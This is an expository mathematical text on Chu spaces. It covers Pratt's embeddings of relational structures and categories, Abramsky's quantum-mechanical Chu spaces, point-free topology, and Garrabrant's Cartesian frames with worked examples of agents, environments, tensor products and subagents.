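The embedding is full by the argument used for Boolean algebras, applied to addition and scalar multiplication, because the functionals separate vectors.

Enlarging K preserves embeddings. The condition for a Chu morphism only compares entries, so matrices over K have the same morphisms between them when we regard them as matrices over a larger set. We can therefore ask how many values each kind of structure needs.

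For groups in general, homomorphisms to one fixed group G are not enough. Every homomorphism out of a simple group is either one-to-one or trivial, so a simple group with more elements than G has only the trivial homomorphism to G. Its matrix would have a single constant column, as ℤ/3 did over {0, 1}.

### Relations as lists of what is absent

Pratt's 1993 solution doesn't use a target group. An n-ary relation on a set X is a set R of n-tuples of elements of X. A homomorphism from (X, R) to (Y, S) is a function from X to Y that sends every tuple in R to a tuple in S.

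*Chu Spaces* represents a set X with an n-ary relation R by a matrix whose points are the elements of X. A state is an n-tuple (a₁, …, aₙ) of subsets of X such that every tuple (x₁, …, xₙ) in R has xᵢ in aᵢ for at least one i. The entry at a point x and a state (a₁, …, aₙ) is the set of indices i for which aᵢ contains x. There are 2ⁿ such sets of indices, so the value set K has 2ⁿ elements.

The condition is easier to understand through complements. If bᵢ is the complement of aᵢ in X, then (a₁, …, aₙ) is a state exactly when the box b₁ × … × bₙ contains no tuple of R. Pratt (1998), in *Altavista and Chu spaces*, describes this as listing how things dissociate instead of how they associate.

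To prove that the embedding is full, let f be a function from X to Y. Preimages commute with complements, so we can work with boxes.

Suppose f is a homomorphism and the box b₁ × … × bₙ contains no tuple of S. Then f⁻¹(b₁) × … × f⁻¹(bₙ) contains no tuple of R, because f would send such a tuple to a tuple of S in b₁ × … × bₙ. So the preimage of every target state is a source state.

Conversely, suppose f sends some tuple (x₁, …, xₙ) of R to a tuple not in S. The box with sides {f(x₁)}, …, {f(xₙ)} contains only that tuple, so it gives a state of the target. The preimage of the box contains (x₁, …, xₙ), which is in R, so the preimage is not a state of the source, and f fails the test. The proof also works for infinite n.

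The smallest interesting case has two points, a and b, and the relation R = {(a, b)}. A state is a pair of subsets (a₁, a₂) such that a is in a₁ or b is in a₂. We can write each entry as two digits, the first for membership of a₁ and the second for membership of a₂. A column then gives a code to a and a code to b, and it is a state if a's first digit is 1 or b's second digit is 1:

| | b: 00 | b: 01 | b: 10 | b: 11 |
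|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a: 00** | – | state | – | state |
| **a: 01** | – | state | – | state |
| **a: 10** | state | state | state | state |
| **a: 11** | state | state | state | state |

So 12 of the 16 possible columns are states. A homomorphism must send (a, b) to itself, so the identity is the only one. Exchanging a and b, for example, is not a homomorphism. One state gives a the code 10 and b the code 01, and the exchange turns it into the column that gives a the code 01 and b the code 10, which is not a state.

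An operation with n arguments is a relation with n + 1 places. The multiplication of a group becomes the set of triples (x, y, z) with xy = z, so groups embed in Chu(Set, 8). This relation is enough because a function between groups that preserves products also preserves the identity and inverses. The online introduction *Chu are you* describes the eight values as combinations of red, green and blue, with one colour for each place in the relation. The group with one element has only one triple, with that element in all three places, so the element's entry can be any combination except the one with no colour, which gives seven states.

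A single four-place relation, the set of all (x, y, x + y, xy), records both operations of a ring. Sixteen values are therefore enough for functions that preserve sums and products. This agrees with *The Stone Gamut*, where Pratt claims that groups, rings, fields, graphs and categories all appear by the time K has 16 elements.

For structures with several relations, *Chu Spaces* joins one tuple from each relation into a single long tuple and applies the theorem to the set of long tuples. This fails if one of the relations is empty, because there are then no long tuples and every function preserves the empty set. We can fix this without adding values by defining a state as a list of boxes, one for each relation, with each box disjoint from its relation. To check that a function preserves one relation, we use states in which all the other boxes are empty.

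If the elements come in different sorts, such as the vertices and edges of a graph, each entry also records its element's sort. Morphisms preserve entries, so they can't send a vertex to an edge. Entries can also encode a topology. For a topological group, Pratt uses 16 values, the subsets of a four-element set, which can be written as four binary digits. Three of the digits can describe a box of triples that misses the multiplication relation, and the fourth can describe an open set. A function between topological groups then gives a morphism exactly when it is a continuous homomorphism.

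The general recipe rarely gives the smallest Chu space. For the chain a ≤ b, whose relation is {(a, a), (a, b), (b, b)}, it gives eight states over four values, while representing the chain by its upper sets takes only three states and two values. For ℤ/3, the states are the boxes b₁ × b₂ × b₃ in which b₃ contains no sum of a member of b₁ and a member of b₂. There are 214 of them, compared with three in the matrix above.

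### Every small category

Pratt also considered categories whose objects need not be sets with relations. In 1996 he proved that every small category C, meaning one whose arrows form a set, embeds fully in Chu(Set, K), where K is that set of arrows.

The embedding sends an object c to the matrix whose points are the arrows into c and whose states are the arrows out of c. The entry at a point a and a state x is the composite x ∘ a. An arrow h from c to d sends a point a to h ∘ a, and it sends a state y of d back to y ∘ h. The condition for a Chu morphism is

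y ∘ (h ∘ a) = (y ∘ h) ∘ a,

which is the associative law.

To show that there are no other morphisms, let (f, g) be any Chu morphism from the matrix of c to the matrix of d. Then y ∘ f(a) = g(y) ∘ a for every arrow a into c and every arrow y out of d. Setting both a and y to identities gives f(id_c) = g(id_d). The left side is an arrow into d and the right side is an arrow out of c, so both are the same arrow h from c to d. Setting only y to the identity gives f(a) = h ∘ a, and setting only a to the identity gives g(y) = y ∘ h. So (f, g) comes from h, and from no other arrow, since h = f(id_c).

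For example, a group is a category with one object, whose arrows are the group's elements. The matrix of that object is the group's multiplication table. For ℤ/3, the entry at a and x is x + a, and the morphisms from the matrix to itself are the three translations a ↦ a + h. This is essentially Cayley's theorem that every group is a group of permutations.

ℤ/3 now has four matrices:

| Columns | Values | States | Functions that pass |
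|---|---|---|---|
| homomorphisms to the two-element group | 2 | 1 | all 27 |
| homomorphisms to ℤ/3 | 3 | 3 | the 3 homomorphisms |
| boxes that contain no sum | 8 | 214 | the 3 homomorphisms |
| arrows out of the single object | 3 | 3 | the 3 translations |

One of the last two matrices represents the group as an object among other groups, and the other represents the group itself as a category.

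In *Set theory vs category theory* (Pratt, 1998), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Pratt responds to a reader who asked why categories have no representation theorem like those for groups and Boolean algebras. He says that Czech mathematicians found several in the late 1960s. One represents every small category as a category of directed graphs, and another uses semigroups, which are sets with an associative operation. Pratt objects that these theorems ignore the objects' existing elements. For the category of quotient groups of the integers, for example, the semigroup theorem represents the two-element group as an infinite semigroup.

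The embedding by arrows has a similar defect, because the points of c are arrows rather than elements of c. Pratt therefore proved another version for concrete categories, in which every object has an underlying set and the arrows are functions between these sets. In this version, the points of c are its elements, the states are the arrows out of c, and the entry at x and h is h(x). The value set is the disjoint union of the underlying sets of all objects.

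The proof again uses an identity. Let f be a function from the elements of b to the elements of c that passes the test. The identity of c is a state of c, and evaluating it at the points f(x) gives the column x ↦ f(x). Because f passes the test, this is a column of b, so there is an arrow h out of b with h(x) = f(x) for every x. The values of h are elements of c and of no other object, so h is an arrow from b to c, and f is the function it induces.

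If b has no elements, the column is empty and does not determine where h goes. Pratt credits Peter Freyd with noticing this gap and closes it by requiring that an object without elements have an arrow to every object.

The two-element group keeps its two points under this embedding but needs a state for every arrow out of it. Pratt admits that he has moved the difficulty from the points to the states, and asks, "Who has ever seen an open set or cares about how many there are?" This is a reasonable answer for someone who starts from points, but it fits less well with his own view that points and states are equally basic, since transposing the matrices moves all the difficulty back to the points.

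### Quantum systems

The embeddings so far start from a known class of maps and choose the columns to fit it. Abramsky (2009), in *Big Toy Models*, instead starts with the basic formula of quantum mechanics and asks which maps result. A quantum system has a Hilbert space, which is a complex vector space with an inner product that is complete for the resulting notion of distance. Each non-zero vector describes a physical state of the system, and each closed subspace corresponds to a question with the answer yes or no. If ψ is a vector and S a subspace, the probability of the answer "yes" is

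‖P ψ‖² / ‖ψ‖²,

where P projects vectors perpendicularly onto S. For example, let ψ be (1, 1, 0). The probability is ½ for the line through (1, 0, 0), 1 for the plane of the first two coordinates, and 0 for the line through (0, 0, 1).

The physical states are the points of a Chu space over the interval [0, 1], and the questions are its states. We call the physical states vectors to avoid confusing them with the states of the Chu space. Abramsky traces this view to a 1963 book on quantum mechanics by Mackey, whose pairs of vector spaces had led to the Chu construction.

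Two vectors have equal rows exactly when one is a multiple of the other. If we merge equal rows, the points become the rays (one-dimensional subspaces), which physicists usually take as the states of a system.

Let H and L be Hilbert spaces of dimension greater than 2, and let (f, g) be a Chu morphism between their matrices, with f acting on rays and g on questions. Abramsky proves that if f is one-to-one, it comes from a unitary or antiunitary map U from H to L, which is unique up to a phase (a complex factor of absolute value 1). Unitary maps are the linear bijections that preserve inner products, and they describe how a system evolves in time. Antiunitary maps, such as time reversal, are similar but replace every scalar by its complex conjugate. Conversely, every such U gives a Chu morphism, with g taking preimages under U.

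The proof relies on the fact that the probability is 1 exactly when the vector lies in the subspace and 0 exactly when it is perpendicular to the subspace.

- By the first fact, a ray φ lies in g(S) exactly when f(φ) lies in S. Take S to be the ray f(ψ). Since f is one-to-one, the only ray in g(S) is ψ, so g sends f(ψ) back to ψ.
- The map f also respects planes. If φ lies in the plane of ψ and χ, let S be the plane of f(ψ) and f(χ). The subspace g(S) contains ψ and χ and so also φ, which means that f(φ) lies in S.
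- By the second fact, φ is perpendicular to ψ exactly when f(φ) is perpendicular to f(ψ).

A version of Wigner's theorem, a classical result about quantum symmetries, then gives a linear or antilinear map U that induces f and preserves inner products, up to conjugation in the antilinear case. This version requires a dimension greater than 2, because in a two-dimensional space each ray is perpendicular to only one other, so perpendicularity puts little constraint on f.

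It remains to show that U is onto L. Suppose that χ is not in the image of U. No ray of H goes to the ray of χ, so g sends the ray of χ to the zero subspace, for which the probability is always 0. Hence χ is perpendicular to the whole image. But the sum of χ and a non-zero vector of the image is also outside the image and is not perpendicular to it, a contradiction. Most versions of Wigner's theorem have to assume that the map is onto, but here this follows from the equation for a Chu morphism.

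For example, the obvious inclusion of ℂ³ in ℂ⁴ preserves all inner products but is not part of a Chu morphism. For vectors from ℂ³, the question in ℂ⁴ that corresponds to the line spanned by (1, 0, 0, 1) has a probability of "yes" that is sometimes positive but never more than ½. No question about ℂ³ gives these probabilities, because every non-zero subspace gives probability 1 for its own vectors.

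Abramsky calls the assumption that f is one-to-one "annoying" and leaves open whether the theorem needs it. In finite dimensions it does not, as a count of parameters shows. For any ray k of L, the rays that f sends to k fill the subspace g(k). Suppose some g(k) has dimension d ≥ 2, and choose a plane in L that contains k. As a ray s moves around this plane, the projection onto g(s) varies smoothly, so g(s) always has dimension d. Perpendicular rays in the plane have perpendicular subspaces, so the rays of H that f sends into the plane fill a subspace of dimension 2d and have 4d − 2 real parameters. But each of these rays lies in some g(s), so 2d parameters are enough to describe them: 2 for s and 2d − 2 for a ray in g(s). Since 4d − 2 is greater than 2d when d ≥ 2, this is impossible.

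The Chu morphisms between quantum systems depend on the matrices chosen to represent them as well as on the systems. *Chu Spaces* mentions the complex numbers as a value set for Hilbert spaces. If the columns are the complex-valued continuous linear functionals, the Chu morphisms are all the continuous linear maps. If the values are probabilities instead, the only Chu morphisms are the symmetries.

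### How many values quantum systems need

The proof uses only whether a probability is 0, 1 or something in between. Abramsky concludes that three values suffice: "definitely no", "definitely yes" and "maybe". Pratt and others had used three values to study concurrent processes, where the values mean before, during and after an event.

There are two obvious ways to reduce the three values to two. We can count "maybe" as a no, so that the matrix records whether a vector lies in S, or as a yes, so that it records whether a vector is not perpendicular to S. Abramsky shows that both reductions admit too many maps. For example, the linear map T of ℂ³ that doubles the third coordinate is not unitary, even up to a scalar factor, since it sends the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) to (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2), which are not perpendicular.

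With the first reduction, T is half of a Chu morphism whose other half, g, sends S to the subspace T⁻¹(S), because T(ψ) lies in S exactly when ψ lies in T⁻¹(S). With the second, T(ψ) is perpendicular to S exactly when ψ lies in T⁻¹(S^⊥), where S^⊥ is the subspace of vectors perpendicular to S, so g sends S to the subspace perpendicular to T⁻¹(S^⊥). With three values, both conditions apply to the same g, so g(S) must equal both subspaces. This forces the map to preserve perpendicularity, which T does not do.

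These are only two of the ways to sort probabilities into two classes. Abramsky left open whether any other would work, and noted that a negative answer would suggest an unexpected role for three-valued logic in the foundations of quantum mechanics.

*A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* uses the Chu construction in physics differently. It starts from any theory of processes that can be run in sequence or side by side, builds from it a closed category to replace the category of sets, and applies the construction to that category. The points of an object are the interventions an agent can make, and its states are the contexts in which the agent can make them. The tensor product combines two agents who cannot communicate. Its dual, A ⅋ B = (A* ⊗ B*)*, lets them communicate freely, and a third operation allows messages in one direction only. The model's physical meaning lies largely in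 these operations, which play no part in Abramsky's theorem.

### What "universal" means here

In March 1998 Pratt wrote that "dissociation can encode association but not conversely", and that no existing notion of concrete structure other than Chu spaces could represent every small concrete category. By 2011, in *Structure from sorts, properties, and composition*, he put "universal" in quotation marks and explained it as containing a great many natural concrete categories.

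Pratt listed three universality theorems in a 1998 talk abstract. Their value sets are the 2ⁿ records for n-ary relations, the arrows of a small category, and the elements of a small concrete category. The first theorem is the most informative because it fixes the number of values in advance. Eight values are enough for all groups, although the category of groups is not small. In the other two, the value set comes from the category being represented, and the matrices list composites or function values that were already part of it. These two theorems show that the definition of a Chu morphism is strict enough to exclude every unwanted map, but they do not simplify the category.

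No single K can represent every concrete category if the objects must keep their elements. The objects of a concrete category can form a chain, where each object has exactly one element and an arrow to every later object. The function between two one-point Chu spaces is a Chu morphism exactly when the set of values in the second space's row is contained in the set for the first. Representing the chain therefore requires a chain of different subsets of K, each contained in the one before. If K has two elements, a chain of subsets has at most three members, for example {0, 1}, {0} and ∅, so a chain of four objects cannot be represented. For any K, a chain with more objects than K has subsets cannot be represented.

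If the representation need not keep the objects' original points, four values are enough for every small category. One of the Czech theorems represents the category by directed graphs, and a directed graph is a set with a binary relation, so it has a matrix over 2² = 4 values. The value set grows in Pratt's theorem because that representation keeps the original points.

A full embedding also gives no information about how objects combine. In the same March message, Pratt compares a Chu space to a dictionary whose words all have the same length. The points are the positions in a word and the states are the words. A state of A ⊗ B is a completed crossword whose horizontal words come from one dictionary and whose vertical words come from the other. The points of A ⊗ B are the squares, each of which is a pair of positions. He adds that deciding whether a crossword has any solution is NP-complete,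 which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

For vector spaces, these squares are too few. Let V be the two-dimensional space over the field with two elements, which has four vectors and four functionals. The ordinary tensor product V ⊗ V has 16 elements. The tensor product of the matrices has 16 points (v, w), and its states are the 16 bilinear functions. The seven points that involve the zero vector all have the same row of zeros, and the other nine have different rows, leaving only 10 distinct rows. These correspond to the elements of the form v ⊗ w, so the other six elements of V ⊗ V, such as e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂, are missing. Barr's pairs include them because their points already form a vector space. Sums also differ, since the sum of two Chu spaces has the disjoint union of their points, whereas the sum of two vector spaces consists of pairs.

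In the 2011 slides, Pratt proposes giving both sides more structure. He chooses some objects of a category as sorts and others as properties. The elements of an object u are the arrows from the sorts to u, its states are the arrows from u to the properties, and each entry is the composite of an element and a state. A graph can then have vertices and edges as separate sorts, linked by operations that give each edge's source and target. He calls the resulting structures communes. They include all Chu spaces, but in general their category is not its own dual.

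### Spaces without enough points

Vickers's objection to a mere set of points concerns spaces described without points, such as locales. A locale is given only by an ordered collection of open sets with unions and finite intersections, and some locales have no points at all. One example consists of the open subsets of the line that equal the interior of their closure, with the union of a family replaced by the interior of the closure of its union. Its matrix would have many columns but no rows, so nothing would distinguish the columns.

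Pratt had suggested replacing the category of sets with a suitable topos, and {0, 1} with the topos's object of truth values. Vickers answered that this would make the problem worse, because points are harder to find without the axiom of choice. In *Terminology for point-free topology?* (Pratt, 2023), Pratt replied that he had no intuition for the pairing in such a category, and proposed that a dense set of points, suitably defined, should be enough. For n-dimensional space, he suggested the points whose coordinates are fractions whose denominators are powers of 2.

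Density in the usual sense is not enough, because the whole line and the line without √2 are different open sets that contain the same rational numbers, so their columns would be equal. Pratt also conceded a limit to his proposal. If "point-free" means replacing an actual point by a generic one, he wrote, "I no longer see how to represent a locale as a Chu space".

Pratt's theorem for small categories already uses the generalized points that Vickers preferred, since the points of c there are all the arrows into c. It therefore applies to any small category of locales, even if some of the locales have no ordinary points. Vickers added that a single generalized point, the generic one, is enough for most purposes, and that anyone who adapted Chu spaces to include it might as well use it alone. In Pratt's embedding, the generic point of c is its identity arrow, and the proof of fullness recovers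 the whole morphism from its value at that point.

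## Sets and possible worlds: what Cartesian frames take

In Abramsky's matrices, the rows are the states of a quantum system, the columns are questions and the entries are probabilities. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the rows and columns a different meaning. In his matrices the rows are an agent's options, the columns are the ways its environment might be, and each entry is the possible world that results from an option and an environment. He named these matrices Cartesian frames and developed their theory in a sequence of online posts that began in October 2020. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides of a talk from that month, uses the example of an agent who decides whether to carry an umbrella:

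| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | UR | US |
| **no umbrella** | NR | NS |

The four entries are four different worlds. In US, for example, the agent carries an umbrella and the sun shines.

Formally, a Cartesian frame over a set W is a Chu space (A, E, ·) over W. Garrabrant writes in his first post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, that frames "are exactly Chu spaces". He uses a new name because he interprets them as statements about agency, and this interpretation raises different mathematical questions.

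Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, introduce part of the theory to philosophers. They call the frames Cartesian because each one formally separates an agent from its environment. Pratt had also connected Chu spaces with Descartes, but through his distinction between mind and body.

### The translation

Garrabrant took his symbols from linear logic, so ⊥ now denotes the dualizing object of Chu(Set, W), which we called D in the general theorem. Here C and D denote frames, with options A and B and environments E and F respectively, and ⊔ is the disjoint union. The formulas below appear in *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the definitions in Garrabrant's posts.

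| Chu spaces | Cartesian frames | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| value set K | W | the possible worlds |
| point | a in A | an option of the agent |
| state | e in E | a possible environment |
| transpose | C* = (E, A) | agent and environment exchange roles |
| sum | C ⊕ D = (A ⊔ B, E × F) | the agent chooses which situation it is in |
| product | C & D = (A × B, E ⊔ F) | the environment determines which situation the agent is in |
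| tensor product | C ⊗ D = (A × B, Hom(C, D*)) | two agents act as a team |
| par | C ⅋ D = (Hom(C*, D), E × F) | the two environments act as a team |
| internal hom | C ⊸ D = (Hom(C, D), A × F) | D with a gap that the agent of C can fill |
| unit of ⊗ | 1 = ({a}, W) | the environment determines the world |
| dualizing object | ⊥ = (W, {e}) | the agent chooses the world |
| initial object | 0 = (∅, {e}) | the agent has no options |
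| terminal object | ⊤ = ({a}, ∅) | the agent has an option but no environment |

The formulas for ⊗ and ⊸ are the same as in the general theorem, because for sets the pullback in that theorem is the set of Chu morphisms. An environment of C ⊸ D is an option of C paired with an environment of D, and the agent chooses the interface that connects C to D.

The slides show how a product works by splitting the umbrella example in two. Let C have the single environment "rain" and the entries UR and NR, and let D have the single environment "sun" and the entries US and NS. Then C & D has 2 × 2 options and 1 + 1 environments:

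| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **always carry** | UR | US |
| **never carry** | NR | NS |
| **carry only in rain** | UR | NS |
| **carry only in sun** | NR | US |

An option of C & D is a pair with one component for each kind of weather. This agent can see the weather before deciding, so an option is a plan rather than a single action.

The sum of the same two frames has 2 + 2 options and 1 × 1 environments. Its only column contains all four worlds, so the agent chooses the weather as well as the umbrella, and the frame is ⊥ over the four worlds. (One of the slides calls ⊤ an initial object. It is terminal.)

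### Two agents as a team

A lamp over a staircase, with one switch at the bottom and another at the top, gives an example of a tensor product. Flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. Anna stands at the bottom and Ben at the top. Let 0 be the world in which the lamp is off and 1 the world in which it is on.

Anna can set her switch down (a₁) or up (a₂). The rest of the circuit lights the lamp either when her switch is up (e₁) or when it is down (e₂). Her frame is therefore the swap matrix, and so is Ben's.

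The options of the tensor product are the four pairs of settings. An environment is a morphism (g, h) from Anna's frame to the transpose of Ben's, so it satisfies

b·g(a) = a·h(b)

for every option a of Anna's and every option b of Ben's. For each setting of Anna's switch, g tells us how the circuit responds to Ben, and for each setting of Ben's switch, h tells us how it responds to Anna. The equation requires both descriptions to result in the same world.

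The swap matrix is equal to its transpose, and its only morphisms to itself are the identity and the exchange. The tensor product therefore has four options and two environments:

| | identity | exchange |
|---|---|---|
| **both down** | 0 | 1 |
| **Anna down, Ben up** | 1 | 0 |
| **Anna up, Ben down** | 1 | 0 |
| **both up** | 0 | 1 |

The two environments are the two ways to wire the lamp. In one, the lamp is on when the switches differ, and in the other, it is on when they match. The first and last rows are equal, and so are the middle two. Merging equal rows leaves the swap matrix, with the options "match" and "differ". Anna and Ben together can do no more with the lamp than either can alone.

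Suppose C and D each have one option and one environment, with entry w in C and a different world v in D. There is only one candidate for the pair (g, h), and it fails because the equation would require v = w. So C ⊗ D has one option and no environment, which makes it ⊤. The world is certain to be w in C and v in D, so no environment could contain both agents. If both entries are w, the tensor product also has one option and one environment, with entry w.

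The same obstruction appears whenever two agents can force incompatible results. Suppose C has a row whose entries all lie in some set S of worlds, and D has a row with no entry in S. In any environment of C ⊗ D, these two rows would have to produce a world both inside and outside S, so C ⊗ D has no environments. The frames for rain and sun above are an example, because every entry of one is a rainy world and every entry of the other is a sunny one.

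The umbrella frame has no team with itself either. One of its rows guarantees an umbrella and the other guarantees no umbrella, and a team would let the agent choose both rows at once. The swap matrix does not have this problem because neither of its rows guarantees anything about the lamp.

### Why repeated rows and columns do not count

We merged equal rows to simplify the staircase example, but Garrabrant and his coauthors do so for a more general reason. If two options lead to the same world in every environment, they are the same act as far as the agent is concerned. Likewise, two environments with equal columns give the same world for every option. The biextensional collapse of a frame merges all equal rows and all equal columns, and two frames are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are isomorphic. Garrabrant and his coauthors generally work up to this equivalence.

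*Biextensional Equivalence*, the third post in the sequence, mainly uses another description of the same relation, called homotopy equivalence. Two morphisms (g, h) and (g′, h′) from C to D are homotopic if (g, h′) is also a morphism. C and D are homotopy equivalent if there are morphisms in both directions whose composites, in either order, are homotopic to the identity.

Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to itself. It is homotopic to the identity when g together with the identity on environments is a morphism, which means that g(a)·e = a·e for all a and e. So g sends each option to one with an equal row. Because (g, h) is a morphism, a·h(e) = g(a)·e = a·e, so h sends each environment to one with an equal column.

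Every frame is homotopy equivalent to its collapse. The morphisms between them send each option or environment to its class and each class to one of its members, and their composites are homotopic to the identities. A composite homotopic to the identity sends each row and column to an equal one, so in a frame without repeated rows or columns it must be the identity. Homotopy equivalences between such frames are therefore isomorphisms.

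Under this convention, all rows of a frame without environments are equal, since there is no column in which they could differ. The tensor product of the rain and sun frames has four options but no environments, so it collapses to ⊤.

Merging the equal rows of the staircase frame corresponds to Barr's correction of the tensor product for abelian groups, which kept his construction within the non-singular pairs. Garrabrant instead keeps all frames and compares them up to equivalence.

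Both conventions lead to the same results, because the tensor product respects equivalence. Each environment of C ⊗ D is a completed crossword in Pratt's sense, with the columns of C as the words in one direction and the columns of D as the words in the other. Duplicating a row or column of C can only duplicate rows of the tensor product or its columns, which are the crosswords.

### Subagents and the dualizing object

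The example that Garrabrant and his coauthors use for morphisms is a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. The worlds are numbers that record how much she likes each outcome. The seaside road has a view when the sun shines, but rain makes her late. The highway is always fast. She then discovers a country road, which is fast in any weather and has a nice view:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
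| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let D be this frame and let C be the same frame without the country road. There are exactly two morphisms from C to D. One sends every road and every kind of weather to itself. The other sends both roads to the highway and all weather to "cloud", which works because both roads have the value 5 under cloud.

Garrabrant describes a morphism from C to D as an interface through which the agent of C can interact with the environment of D. He adds that we can take its existence to mean that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. This comparison is loose. For example, let P be the frame with one option, one environment and the entry 5. There is a morphism from C to P, which picks out cloudy weather, and one from P to C, which picks out the highway. Each agent would then be at least as strong as the other, although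 C's agent has a real choice and P's has none.

The definition of a subagent is more demanding, and it uses the dualizing object. Recall that ⊥ has the worlds as its options and a single environment, which we call j, with w·j = w. A morphism (g, h) from C to ⊥ picks an environment e = h(j) of C, and then the equation for a morphism forces

g(a) = g(a)·j = a·e.

So g is the column of e, viewed as a function from options to worlds, and each environment of C gives exactly one such morphism. In general, C ⊸ ⊥ ≅ C*, and the options of C* are the environments of C.

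C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if every morphism from C to ⊥ is a composite C → D → ⊥. A morphism from D to ⊥ is an environment f of D, and composing it with a morphism (g, h) from C to D gives the environment h(f) of C. So C ◁ D exactly when, for every environment e of C, there are a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an environment f of D with h(f) = e.

The driver meets this condition, because the morphism that sends each road and each kind of weather to itself covers rain, cloud and sun. D is not a subagent of C, because the value 6 of the country road does not occur in C and so there is no morphism from D to C. The frame P is a subagent of C, but C is not a subagent of P, because the only morphism from C to P covers only cloud.

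Sometimes no single morphism covers every environment. Every frame is a subagent of ⊥, because any morphism to ⊥ factors through ⊥ itself. The umbrella frame has two morphisms to ⊥, one covering only rain and the other only sun. The agent of ⊥ chooses both the umbrella and the weather, so we can think of it as a team in which the agent of the umbrella frame decides about the umbrella and a second member decides about the weather. Each morphism from the umbrella frame to ⊥ is then a choice by the second member.

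This example also shows how the relation differs from the usual categorical notion of a subobject, a monic arrow into an object. A morphism of frames is monic exactly when it is one-to-one on options and onto on environments. If there is a monic morphism from C to D, as there is for the driver's frames, then C ◁ D, because that morphism covers every environment. But there is no monic morphism from the umbrella frame to ⊥, since a function from one environment to two is never onto.

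The authors intend the relation to cover both a member of a team and an agent that has committed to not using some of its options. In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, Garrabrant distinguishes the two cases by noting that the committed agent has fewer options, while the team member has less refined ones.

The relation is transitive. Suppose that C₀ ◁ C₁ and C₁ ◁ C₂, and let φ be any morphism from C₀ to ⊥. Since C₀ ◁ C₁, we can write φ = φ₁ ∘ α, with α from C₀ to C₁ and φ₁ from C₁ to ⊥. Since C₁ ◁ C₂, we can write φ₁ = φ₂ ∘ β, with β from C₁ to C₂ and φ₂ from C₂ to ⊥. Then

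φ = φ₂ ∘ (β ∘ α),

so φ factors through C₂.

This proof uses only composition, so it would work with any object of any category in place of ⊥. But the choice of object affects what the relation means, and replacing ⊥ with ⊤, for example, makes the relation much weaker. Every frame has exactly one morphism to ⊤, and it factors through D whenever there is a morphism from C to D, so we get back the loose comparison in which C and P are equally strong. The dualizing object ⊥ gives a useful relation because the morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond to the environments of C.

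### Changing the set of worlds

A set W of possible worlds describes the world at some level of detail. We can move to another level with a function p from W to another set V. Applying p to every entry of a frame C over W gives a frame p°(C) over V with the same options and environments. If p is onto, Garrabrant calls V a coarse version of W and W a refined version of V.

A morphism (g, h) from C to D satisfies g(a)·f = a·h(f) for all a and f. The equation still holds after we apply p to both sides, so (g, h) is also a morphism from p°(C) to p°(D). Composition and identities do not change, so p° is a functor from Chu(Set, W) to Chu(Set, V). In the general construction, any arrow between two value objects gives such a functor by composition with the pairings.

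When p is one-to-one, the morphisms stay the same, as we saw when we enlarged K. But p can add new morphisms if it merges worlds. For example, if p sends both 0 and 1 to the same world, the number of morphisms from the swap matrix to itself rises from 2 to 16.

Garrabrant and his coauthors use snacks as an example. An agent either asks for chocolate or does not, and the environment determines what is available:

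| | orange | apple | orange and chocolate | apple and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask** | o | a | c | c |
| **don't ask** | o | a | o | a |

The agent enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3. Let p send o and a to 2 and c to 3. The new rows are 2 2 3 3 and 2 2 2 2, and merging equal columns leaves

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask** | 2 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

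The frame no longer distinguishes between fruits, and the collapse removes the environments that differ only in this respect.

The country road can disappear in the same way. Let p send the driver's outcomes to "late" and "on time". Only the outcome with value 1 is late, so the rows for the highway and the country road both become "on time" in every weather. The coarse versions of C and D are equivalent, so each is a subagent of the other, although D was not a subagent of C before coarsening. Coarsening preserves existing subagent relations, because the morphisms that cover the environments of C are still morphisms afterwards, and it can also create new ones.

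A frame also becomes a normal-form game if p assigns each world a pair of utilities, one for the agent and one for the environment. Garrabrant concedes in the *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that it is a bit odd to think of an environment as having a utility function.

In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post, he shows that p° preserves the additive operations, which include ⊕ and &. The formulas make this easy to see, since sums and products rearrange entries without comparing them. p° does not preserve the tensor product, which does compare entries. For example, if two frames each have one option and one environment, with different entries w and v, their tensor product is ⊤, and applying p° to it gives ⊤ again. But if p merges w and v, applying p° first makes the two frames equal, and their tensor product then has an environment, while ⊤ has none.

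In general, every environment of C ⊗ D gives an environment of p°(C) ⊗ p°(D), because a morphism from C to D* remains a morphism after we apply p°. Together with the identity on options, this gives a morphism

p°(C) ⊗ p°(D) → p°(C ⊗ D).

So p° preserves the tensor product in the lax sense of Pavlović's theorem. The coarse frames admit every team environment that the fine ones do, and possibly others that the details of the fine worlds ruled out.

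Going from coarse worlds to fine ones is harder because a coarse world can correspond to several fine ones. Garrabrant's solution is to let the environment decide. Let D = (B, F) be a frame over W, and let Z = (X, Y) be a frame over B, so that every entry of Z is an option of D. Then D°(Z) is the frame over W with options X and environments Y × F, and its entry at x and (y, f) is

(x·y)·f.

The agent of D°(Z) chooses x and the environment supplies y. Together they determine an option of D, which is then paired with the environment f. If F has only one element, D° applies a function to the entries of Z, so it reduces to the functor p°.

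To refine the snack example, let D have the options 2 and 3 and two environments. Both environments send 3 to chocolate, but one sends 2 to an orange and the other to an apple. If Z is the small frame above, D°(Z) has two options, 2 × 2 environments, and the same entries as the original frame.

Refinement restores the original here because the environment already determined the fruit. Suppose instead that the agent can choose between an apple and an orange and there is only one environment. After coarsening, both rows contain a 2 and collapse to one. Refining then gives a frame with one option and two environments, in which the environment determines the fruit. Coarsening after refining, however, always returns a frame equivalent to the original.

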